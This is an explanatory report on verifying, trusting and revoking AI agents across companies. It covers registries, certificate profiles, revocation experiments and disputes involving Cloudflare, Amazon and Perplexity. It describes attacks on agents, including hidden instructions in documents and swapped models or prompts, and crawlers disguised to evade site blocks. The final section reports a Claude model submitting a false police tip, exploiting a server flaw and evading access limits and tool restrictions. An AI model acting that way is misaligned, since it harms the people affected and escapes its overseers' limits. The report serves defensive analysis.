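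Each side decides how much to check. For example, an agent verifying a server can rely on the server's public certificate alone, compare it with a fingerprint in the domain name system, or consult the log as well. If the log is unreachable, the agent falls back to the weaker checks and records this. Browsers' revocation checks had a similar weakness. A company that sends large payments through an agent should have it refuse to continue when the log is unreachable.

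On 20 March Acme retires the agent and asks the registration authority to revoke it. The authority marks the registration as revoked, logs the change and tells Acme which four domain records to delete. The private CA is supposed to update its revocation information within five minutes. Acme itself has to shut down the agent's process, because none of these steps does so.

The authority must also revoke a registration if control of the domain changes. Outside monitors can compare an agent's live records with the log and report differences, but the authority must not act on a single monitor's report and must check the evidence itself. It can then suppress the agent, a reversible step that removes it from directories.

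These checks cover the agent's records, not its conduct. If Acme's agent flooded the courier with false claims while its records stayed in order, the courier could not get it revoked under this design. The courier could refuse the agent on its own server, but other companies would not learn of the problem from the log. Courtney and colleagues leave reputation to separate services that would score agents on matters such as disputed transactions.

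### What an ANS registration proves

An agent's owner must register a new version whenever its software changes. But the log proves only which version the owner declared, and when. An owner could change the agent's instructions and keep the old version number. The developer of the underlying model could also update it on its own servers, perhaps without the owner noticing. Courtney and colleagues list evidence of which code is running as future work.

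Agent Name Service (ANS) leaves decisions about permission to the applications that use it, according to the project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, goes further than this design allows, saying that agents will be able to confirm what other agents are authorized to do. Sine also says that businesses will be able to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is the chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS.

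Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a purchasing agent and quietly makes it favor the supplier's products, while the software and domain name stay the same. ANS would detect a change in the domain's registered owner, but if the supplier bought the whole company that ran the agent, the domain's records might not change.

Even impersonation remains possible under ANS. Courtney and colleagues begin with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier while an impostor operates from a similar domain. The impostor could register with ANS too, since registration requires only control of a domain and some technical details. ANS would still help a buyer that already knew the supplier's correct domain, but any other buyer would need evidence of the legal entity behind the name, which ANS makes optional.

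### Who runs ANS

A technical steering committee writes the rules for the Agent Name Service. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, reports that GoDaddy's people hold three of its five seats. The committee must hold an election within 12 months, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats.

GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes the company's own registry, which has a central registration authority. GoDaddy runs this service and also has a majority on the committee that sets the rules it must follow, a conflict of interest much like Google's. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes that the domain industry has a commercial interest in this proposal and in competing ones based on domain names. The cap on committee seats will help, but GoDaddy could still have a lot of influence if most agents registered through it.

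The same organization may also run the registration authority and the log that records its decisions. If it were dishonest or compromised, it could forge entries with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing a fingerprint of the log on a separate public ledger, which would reveal later changes to old entries but not entries that were false when the authority made them.

Courtney and colleagues expect several registration authorities to compete eventually. A shared registry would then give each company's software the roots of all compliant authorities. Whoever decided which authorities were compliant would have much the same power as a browser's root program, but they do not say who that would be. They suggest a standards body like the CA/Browser Forum and leave managing the roots to a future paper. The Forum is a poor model for this job because it cannot remove a CA.

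### A certificate profile with a stop address

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for certificates that any CA could issue to agents. The certificate would name the organization that owns the agent, list what the agent may do, and give it a trust level from 0 to 4. An agent at level 0 should only read information, one at level 3 can make payments, and one at level 4 can take irreversible actions if a person approves each one.

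The CA has to verify the domain and that an authorized platform made the request, but it does not have to judge whether the listed permissions make sense. Sharif also tells companies not to rely on trust levels from another organization's system unless they have specifically arranged to. That is prudent, but a supplier dealing with an unfamiliar agent would then learn little from the agent's trust level. Older software would ignore the new fields and still accept the certificate.

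Sharif wants companies to check for revocation at every interaction, and CAs to update their answers within 60 seconds. This would cut off a misbehaving agent much faster than waiting for its certificate to expire, which could take up to a year. But the live queries would let the CA see which companies an agent was dealing with.

The certificate can also contain the address of a kill switch. When someone sends a signed request to that address, the platform that runs the agent must halt it at once, and the agent can't resume under the same certificate. Sharif requires the platform to authenticate the request but does not specify who may send one. A supplier with a legitimate complaint might have no right to use the switch, but if the platform accepted requests from every supplier, a competitor could stop the agent. The platform must also treat the agent as revoked if the address is unreachable,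 so an attacker could stop the agent by taking the address offline.

Sharif does not explain how anyone would remove a bad CA. The issuer named in the sample certificate is CrossCert, the Korean company whose improper certificates led to Symantec's removal. This is only an example, but under the profile CrossCert could issue certificates to agents like any other CA, and each company would have to decide for itself whether to accept them.

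### Credentials without a public CA

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) does not use CAs. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. KYA-OS uses decentralized identifiers, whose owners publish their own public keys, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. A shopper could sign a credential that lets an agent spend up to a set amount, and a shop could check the signature.

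The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance to KYA-OS. Systems at the lowest level use existing login tokens, and support for revocation starts at the second. So a company that knows only that an agent's system conforms to KYA-OS can't assume that anyone can revoke the agent's credentials through the framework.

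The Foundation says that companies can verify each other's agents without prior coordination, which is true of checking a signature. But a supplier also has to decide whether to believe the signer. A shopper's own signature is good evidence of what the shopper allowed. To accept a statement that an agent belongs to a reputable company, the supplier must already trust the statement's issuer. A task force at the Foundation develops the rules, but the announcement does not name anyone to audit such issuers or exclude them.

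### Financial roots and legal entities

DigiCert has worked with X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry, to create public roots separate from the web's. Ristić reports that they generated the new keys in 2025. DigiCert first marketed the system to financial institutions and later added other uses. The system could supply certificates that identify visitors, which Chrome's roots will no longer support, and agents could use these certificates like any other software. X9's members could keep old equipment working without delaying a change on the web, although their own systems would then stay weaker for longer.

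A supplier cannot tell from a domain name which company it would have to sue. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other legal entities, mainly for financial reporting. ANS lets an agent's owner include its code in the agent's registration, so a supplier could connect agents that one company runs under different domains. But the codes are public and an impostor could copy one, so a code is useful only if the registration authority checks that it belongs to the applicant.

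GLEIF also has a signed digital version of the code, called the vLEI. It qualifies organizations to issue the vLEI to companies, which can then sign credentials for people who act on their behalf. A company could use the same method to show that an agent acts for it, so a supplier would know which legal entity to hold responsible.

### Who could remove a bad issuer

| System | Issuer | Rule-maker | Auditor | Who removes a bad issuer |
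|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority and its private CA | Technical steering committee | None named, but anyone can read the log | Left to future work |
| X.509 agent profile | Any CA | Sharif, as author of the draft | None named | Each company, for itself |
| KYA-OS | Whoever signs the credential | Task force at the Decentralized Identity Foundation | None named | None named |
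| X9 | DigiCert | X9 | Not covered by Ristić | Not covered by Ristić |
| GLEIF's vLEI | Organizations qualified by GLEIF | GLEIF | GLEIF, through its qualification reviews | GLEIF, by ending the qualification |

Only GLEIF's system clearly makes someone responsible for removing an issuer. It also concentrates power, because GLEIF writes the rules, judges whether issuers follow them and controls the root. On the web, a CA that one root program treats unfairly can at least argue its case to the others.

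Where nobody is responsible for deciding which roots to trust, each company that accepts agents has to decide for itself. Some partners will accept one another's credentials without a common root. But separate copies of a root list are slow to correct, as the eMudhra case showed. The same problem would arise if an ANS registration authority's private CA lost its key, because the root would remain in the software of every company that had installed it. Before agents depend on ANS for large payments, the project should appoint someone to withdraw roots and test how quickly a withdrawal reaches those companies.

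### Adoption by late 2026

ANS has the most visible support. The Linux Foundation counted eleven supporting organizations when it launched the project on 10 November 2026, and Rudra names Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert among them. Two tools for finding agents already use it. The directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder has passed the tests for a related standard. These uses show that the software works with other systems, but not that suppliers have begun to admit or refuse agents because of their ANS certificates.

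The Linux Foundation calls the specification formalized, but the project's website still describes its documents as drafts under active development. The earlier version submitted to the IETF expired in October without becoming a standard. Sharif's profile is also an individual draft with no IETF endorsement, and it expires in January 2027. In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation reported early demonstrations of KYA-OS in which agents bought goods for consumers, while task force members were still building prototypes.

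Most suppliers will therefore have to keep using API keys and access tokens for now, or check the signatures that some agents already add to their web requests.

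## Two experiments on trust and revocation between companies' agents

Without a shared authority to remove bad issuers, companies have to accept and cut off one another's agents themselves. Two papers from late 2026 tested parts of this problem. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation (a group of organizations that accept one another's agents) with no common root. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang tested whether a revoked agent actually loses its access.

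### Companies that vouch only for their own agents

In ATI, every company runs its own certificate authority (CA), which issues certificates to that company's agents. Two companies that want to work together exchange their CAs' public keys. Each company then decides how long to keep accepting the other.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent sends a steel supplier a signed request with its certificate attached. Before the supplier's own agent sees the request, the supplier's software checks that the signature matches the certificate, that a CA it accepts issued the certificate, and that the certificate has not expired. It also checks its own list of revoked agents and partners. Finally, it confirms that the CA belongs to the company named in the certificate.

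This limits the damage from a break-in more than the web's system does. Someone who stole the manufacturer's CA key could create any number of fake agents in the manufacturer's name but could not impersonate the supplier's other customers.

However, the companies must already know each other. ATI does not cover how a company finds other members or vets a new one, so it would not help a supplier that receives an order from a company it does not know.

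### How the number of trust decisions grows

In a federation of n members, each member decides whether to accept the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) decisions in all. The eight organizations in the simulation need 56 decisions, or 28 exchanges of keys. A ninth member would add 16 decisions. A hundred members would need 9,900, and a thousand would need 999,000.

These figures are upper limits, because a company only has to accept the partners it deals with. A supplier with 300 customers decides whether to accept each of those 300, however large the federation is. It also has to install a new key whenever one of them replaces its CA's key, and stop accepting any customer whose CA is compromised.

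A shared list would need far fewer decisions. Somebody would examine each of the thousand CAs once, and each company would decide only whether to rely on the list. Browser makers work this way, which is why Google could block eMudhra's weak keys for Chrome's users within a day. In a peer federation of a hundred companies, if one company's CA were compromised, the other 99 would each have to learn about it and block that CA. The advantage of a peer federation is that no single organization can cut a company off from all its partners.

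### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

Each simulated organization had five agents that did the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. The eight organizations used six toolkits for building agents, but the attacks involved only two of the organizations.

Nguyen and Husain devised 14 attacks. They phrased each one in five ways and ran each version three times on five language models. A panel of five models then judged whether each attack had failed. Four of the judges were also being tested, although the panel was unanimous in 86% of trials.

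The share of attacks that failed rose from 43% with no checks to 84% with all the checks turned on. Some attacks failed even without checks because the models refused some requests on their own. For three of the attacks, the researchers ran only the decisive comparisons and worked out the other values from the design. On the 11 attacks they ran in full, the share that failed rose from 40% to 80%.

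| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| A member's CA vouches for another organization's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
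| One organization tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| A document contains hidden instructions for the agent | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The 84% average depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because the researchers designed most of the checks to stop particular attacks on the list. It is not an estimate of how many real attacks ATI would stop.

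The credential checks, which run in code, worked on every model. Without them, two models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind those that companies use in late 2026, so the rates without checks would probably be different today. The checks added only about 174 microseconds to each request, and agents completed 92% of legitimate tasks with them and 91% without.

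In another attack, a compromised partner supplied onboarding material with a hidden payload. The models stopped this 37% of the time on their own, and 93% of the time when the receiving organization had revoked the partner and refused all contact with it. Five trials with this block counted as failures, but the judges returned no verdict in four of them, so the block probably worked nearly every time.

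But the test began after somebody had decided to revoke the partner, so it did not measure how long the other members would take to discover the compromise. DigiNotar knew about its own break-in for almost six weeks before the public did.

### Checking the model and its instructions

An agent's certificate stays valid if someone swaps its model or rewrites its instructions, because its key has not changed. In the model-swap attack, the replacement model did the agent's job, so nothing looked wrong. Before the agent acts, ATI compares the running model, a designated tool and a fingerprint of the instructions with the approved versions. It caught every swapped model and every rewritten set of instructions.

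Such a check could make revocation faster. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including changes to an agent's model or prompt, tampering with its memory, and the removal of a tool. With Agent Name Service, by contrast, a supplier learns only which version the agent's owner declared.

In the simulation, however, each organization checked its own agent before that agent answered the request. Software that Nguyen and Husain released separately is meant to check the visiting agent. The visitor's CA writes the approved configuration into the agent's credential, the visitor's computer sends a signed report of what is running, and the receiving company compares the two. The perfect scores came from the simulation, so they do not show that one company can reliably check another's agent.

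Self-reporting is also a problem, because the manufacturer would both approve the configuration and run the computer that reports on it. If an intruder changed only the agent's instructions, the computer would still report accurately and reveal the change. But a dishonest manufacturer, or an intruder in full control of the computer, could send the supplier a false report. Hardware attestation, which Hurst proposed for CAs, would make reports harder to fake, but ATI does not yet include it.

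### What a single program cannot test

All eight organizations ran inside one program. Signatures never crossed a network, and every organization wrote to the same log. The program checked a visitor's certificate only where the request first entered the federation. When one organization's agent passed the request to another organization, the program checked only whether the second organization had revoked the first.

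Nguyen and Husain's results show that the rules usually give the right answer when every member has up-to-date information. Real companies would have to get that information to one another, and Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute revocations. They also did not measure how long a company would take to recover from a stolen key.

### Sending a revocation to another company

Suppose the manufacturer finds that someone has tampered with its purchasing agent. It cancels the agent's session in its own login system, but the supplier may already have accepted the agent for the next hour. The manufacturer needs to tell the supplier immediately.

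The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used login standards, has approved two standards for such messages. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how the messages travel. The manufacturer's login system (the transmitter) can push each signed notice to the supplier's system (the receiver), or the receiver can poll for new ones. Weeks without a notice could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has broken, so the supplier can request a test notice to check.

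*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of notice, including notices for a revoked session, a changed credential and a new risk level. The profile covers "human or robotic users" but has no notice for a changed model or prompt. The manufacturer could report that its agent's risk level is now high and add a reason, but the supplier's software might not be able to use the reason.

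In the OpenID Foundation's *Call notes* (2025), a participant working on the standards says agents should be able to use them, but asks which events should end an agent's session and what harm that might do.

The supplier does not have to act on a notice, because the Shared Signals standard leaves the response to each deployment. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues), which sets the rules for pushing notices, states that notices "are not commands". It also tells the receiver to acknowledge a notice as soon as it has verified and stored it, before processing it further. The transmitter waits less as a result, but the acknowledgment does not show that anyone has blocked the agent.

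Test notices are also optional for transmitters. A draft profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) would require them, but the working group decided in September to revise the draft and restart its review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

### Six stages of a revocation

A supplier may have many gateways, the programs that pass an agent's calls on to tools such as a database, and each gateway may store a record that the agent has permission. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a revocation into six stages.

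| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The notice is in the queue for delivery |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and has sent a receipt |
| C5 | None of the agent's forbidden calls has taken effect during a set period |

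A revocation is complete when the issuer has recorded it and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway. The evidence for C5 must come from the files and databases themselves, because a gateway's record of what it allowed could be wrong.

Liu and colleagues prove that the records from C0 to C3 cannot show whether a revocation is complete. Their proof compares two cases in which a receiver stores the same notice. In the first, the receiver passes the notice on to all its gateways, and they refuse every call. In the second, its connection to one gateway fails, and a call through that gateway changes a file. The revocation is complete only in the first case, but the records up to C3 are identical in both. Any rule that relies on those records alone must therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

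The proof does not apply to a system with stronger guarantees. For example, the system could guarantee delivery to every gateway within a known time, or its gateways could refuse any agent whose status they had not recently confirmed.

C4 also depends on knowing which gateways and credentials matter. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent may have used its original token to obtain another one. Gateways could all refuse the original token and still accept the new one.

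### Sixteen machines and one broken connection

Liu and colleagues then used 16 cloud machines to reproduce the case with the failed connection. Keycloak, an open-source login server, pushed revocation notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A program made 225 calls through the gateways, and each call would create a file or database entry if allowed through. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

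Next, the researchers used a firewall rule to cut one receiver off from its four gateways and left everything else running. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, but the four isolated gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. After the researchers removed the rule, those gateways received the notice and refused every call. The numbers were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines.

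The result was 112 out of 225, or about half, because the researchers had assigned that many calls to the isolated gateways. It therefore doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice.

The experiment also shows why such a failure could last. Under the push standard, a receiver that has acknowledged a notice is not guaranteed to get it again. Keycloak had marked the notice as delivered, which left no reason to resend it. To catch the failure, someone would have had to see that four gateways had not sent receipts.

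The researchers also tested an AI agent that chose its own calls. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old at the time, and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked its access after its first call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 calls the agent made afterward across 20 runs. When the receivers stored the notice but did not pass it on, all 344 later calls across 20 runs got through, and 145 of them changed a file or a database.

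The agent passed the benchmark's check in only four of the experiment's 60 main runs, which included runs without a revocation. An agent that does its work badly can still alter a lot of data with access it should have lost.

In these tests, one team controlled the login server, the receivers and the gateways. A manufacturer does not control its supplier's gateways, so it would need the supplier to send receipts and would have to trust that they were accurate. The receipts might also reveal details of the supplier's systems. The two companies could agree on receipts by contract, at least for agents that spend large sums.

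### Short lifetimes, notices and refusing when in doubt

A lost revocation notice does less harm if the agent's token expires soon. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. The issuer revokes an agent by declining to renew its token, so the agent keeps access for at most about five more minutes. However, an agent that works around the clock must renew 288 times a day, compared with 24 times for a one-hour token. If the issuer's server goes down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it loses access.

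Microsoft faced this problem with its office software, where users' access tokens normally last an hour. It tried shorter lifetimes but found they made the service less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now sends notices based on the continuous access standard. For example, if an attacker obtains a user's password, Microsoft can cut off an app whose token has 75 minutes left. Notices can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

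Because notices can end access early, Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) calls this reasonable if the applications support the notices. But if a notice doesn't reach every server that enforces it, an intruder could have access for up to 28 hours instead of one hour. Microsoft's system also does not support guest accounts, which companies use to admit people from other organizations, who are the users most like a visiting agent.

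A gateway could instead check the agent's status with the issuer before every call. It then needs a rule for when the issuer does not respond. It can let the agent in (fail open), as browsers usually do when they cannot check a certificate, or block the agent (fail closed).

Liu and colleagues compared these options in a computer model of 1,000 gateways, 20% of which were cut off from the normal source of revocation information. Failing closed reduced legitimate availability by 20%. Failing open avoided that loss, but a gateway that could not check would keep admitting revoked agents. Both methods used 600 messages per gateway.

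One method combined pushed notices, a readable log and gateways that passed notices to one another. It needed only about eight messages per gateway. On average, each gateway let through 0.9 calls from revoked agents, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a log every ten seconds. When the researchers blocked half the gateways, the combined method let through only 1.7 calls but exceeded their message limit. The researchers tested simplified models of each method, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers.

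Some proposals require more than any of these methods can deliver without refusing legitimate agents. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires revocation to take effect "immediately across all endpoints". A gateway that has lost its connection to the issuer cannot receive revocations, so it can meet this requirement only by failing closed, which means refusing every agent whose status it cannot check. An attacker could then stop every agent by taking the issuer's server offline.

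Varying the rule with the risk makes more sense. *Provable Authority* (2026) sets a maximum age for information about an agent's status, based partly on the risk of the transaction. The gateway can ask the issuer directly or accept a signed statement that is recent enough. A steel supplier might accept an hour-old statement from an agent that wants to see prices, but require one less than a minute old for a large order. During a ten-minute outage, most agents could still look up prices, while large orders would have to wait. Failing closed is more practical here than in a browser, because an agent can retry the order later without a person waiting at a screen.

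## Cloudflare, Amazon and Anthropic: who can already shut an agent out

Most of the credentials proposed for agents are still drafts, but some companies can already keep agents out or stop them. Cloudflare filters traffic for a large share of the web and keeps a list of bots it considers well behaved. Amazon blocks shopping agents from its store and has sued the maker of one. Anthropic can stop an agent that runs on its Claude models by cutting off access to them. All three companies used these powers in 2025 or 2026 without involving a certificate authority (CA).

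### How Cloudflare recognizes a bot

Many websites route visitors through Cloudflare's network, which can block a request before it reaches the site's server. Site owners usually want to keep out spam programs but admit search engines, so Cloudflare maintains a list of verified bots. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare's policy gives listed bots access in return for following common-sense rules, including obeying robots.txt, a file in which a site names the automated visitors it does not want. A bot can ignore the file, but the threat of losing the listing gives its operator a reason to comply.

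Bots normally announce their names, but any program can claim to be Google's crawler. Cloudflare can compare the sender's network address with a list that the bot's operator publishes. This check works poorly for agents on rented machines, because unrelated customers may use the same addresses.

Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare helped develop, uses signatures instead. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's location. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time, so a stolen signature can't be used at another site or after it expires. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

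This needs no new CA, but it still depends on the existing ones. The public key arrives over an ordinary encrypted connection, so an attacker who diverted that connection and had a forged certificate for the operator's domain could substitute a false key. A valid signature identifies only the operator, so a shop that ChatGPT's agent visits can't tell from the signature which customer sent the agent.

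### Perplexity loses its listing

Perplexity runs an AI search service that reads web pages to answer questions. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare announced in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity was no longer a verified bot. Customers had complained that the service could still read their pages after they had banned its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules.

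Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity obeyed sites' instructions not to crawl them. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay away, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare found that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, another crawler visited, identifying itself as Chrome on a Mac. This crawler used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and kept changing networks. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared bots and 3 to 6 million from the disguised crawler, across tens of thousands of domains.

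According to thevergetoday's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, Perplexity replied that its user-driven agents fetch a page only when someone asks for it. It also said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser for AI agents that Perplexity used only occasionally, and that Cloudflare had confused the two.

The first point has some force, since a person who asks an assistant to read a public page could have opened it in a browser. But it does not justify disguising a bot when the site's owner has clearly refused it access by blocking it by name.

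Cloudflare attributed the disguised traffic using machine learning and network signals that outsiders cannot check, so Perplexity's objection to the count could be partly right. But a counting mistake would not explain how Perplexity knew what was on the test sites. If Perplexity and BrowserBase had both signed their requests, Cloudflare could have told their declared traffic apart. An operator that wants to hide its crawler will not sign its requests, though, so sites would still have to identify that crawler by its behavior.

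By the time Cloudflare published its evidence against Perplexity, it had removed the company from its list of verified bots and added rules that block the company's disguised crawler on Cloudflare customers' sites. No outside body reviews the list, so Perplexity could only argue in public or ask Cloudflare to reconsider.

### The complaint about a gatekeeper

Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. Critics object that it can therefore shut an agent out of much of the web on its own judgment, even if few site owners have considered the matter. This hurts small developers most, because site owners have little reason to make an exception for an agent they have never heard of.

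Cloudflare also has a commercial interest. In July 2025, a month before it removed Perplexity, it began blocking AI crawlers by default and letting websites charge AI companies for access. So it judges how AI companies behave while helping its customers charge them. Google has a similar conflict of interest because it runs its own CA.

The comparison with Google has limits, though. A Cloudflare customer who wants Perplexity's visits can let them through, whereas a website owner whose CA has lost Chrome's trust can't make Chrome accept the old certificate. Other network companies keep their own lists. With Web Bot Auth, any site can check a signature without Cloudflare, but somebody still has to decide which signers to admit, and a small shop will probably leave that to its network provider.

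### Amazon sues over a shopping agent

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about a year earlier, Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, but started again when it released Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Its central accusation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), is that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

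Amazon has trouble detecting browsers like Comet because, as Search Engine Journal notes, their visits often look the same as those from ordinary browsers. Amazon also told the court that Comet put customers at risk. In August 2025 Brave, a rival browser maker, had published details of a flaw that let attackers use hidden instructions to reach data in a Comet user's other tabs.

Perplexity holds that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sends it, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block* reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying" and argued that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales. Perplexity also said Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the user blocked by the platform* (2026).

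Amazon does have a motive to block outside shopping agents, since it sells advertising and offers its own shopping assistants. Its demand that agents identify themselves is still reasonable. But Perplexity had little reason to make its Comet agent comply, because Amazon could then have easily blocked it.

### The user's permission and the site's permission

Suppose a customer lets Comet use their Amazon account to buy detergent, but Amazon has not allowed Comet into the store. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, because Amazon had refused Comet access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that under this reasoning the customer's consent made no difference.

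Chesney relied on Facebook's earlier court win against Power Ventures and on Amazon's letter telling Perplexity to stop. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected there. Chesney put the order on hold for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The appeals court then paused it for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so it never took effect.

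On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order without ruling that the customer's permission outweighs Amazon's. Its decision rested on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's computer then contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using Comet as a tool. Perplexity had probably not accessed them, so under this law it did not matter whether Amazon had authorized it. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

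The judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges and found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). EFF, Mozilla and three other organizations had supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*).

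The ruling covers only the federal hacking law and its California counterpart, and it leaves open claims based on contracts or other legal duties. The judges also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers.

This limit matters for agents that work between companies. A manufacturer's purchasing agent normally runs on a server and contacts the supplier directly, not through someone's browser, so the manufacturer could not easily argue that somebody else had accessed the supplier's system. A supplier that had told the manufacturer in writing to keep its agent away would probably have a stronger case than Amazon had against Perplexity.

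### Amazon turns to contracts and blocking

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended on how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, so proof of direct contact between the two companies' servers could change the outcome.

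Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon had first asked Meta to take it out of Muse, and Meta declined. From the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and ignores the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. When it launched Muse, Meta said that users' passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. The first two complaints concern security, but the one about recommendations mostly concerns Amazon's sales. Amazon can block Muse over any of them, because a store does not need a judge's approval to refuse a visitor.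 Amazon evidently could recognize Muse, even though it says the agent did not identify itself.

The appeals court noted that its ruling does not stop Amazon from setting terms for its customers, so Amazon could close the accounts of people who shop through an agent, or even sue them. Law professor Eric Goldman says that enforcing every website's terms could expose people to serious liability without their knowledge, but not enforcing them would leave a site without legal help even when it has clearly refused an agent. He also points out that site operators need the power to keep out attackers but tend to claim more of it than they need.

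### The tip about an unsolved murder

Unlike Amazon, the Philadelphia police did not know whose agent they were dealing with. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

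Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger that Anthropic took months to tell them.

Two days after contacting the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts cases of this kind of behavior into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects outside the company. It notified the government agencies involved and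 briefed the White House.

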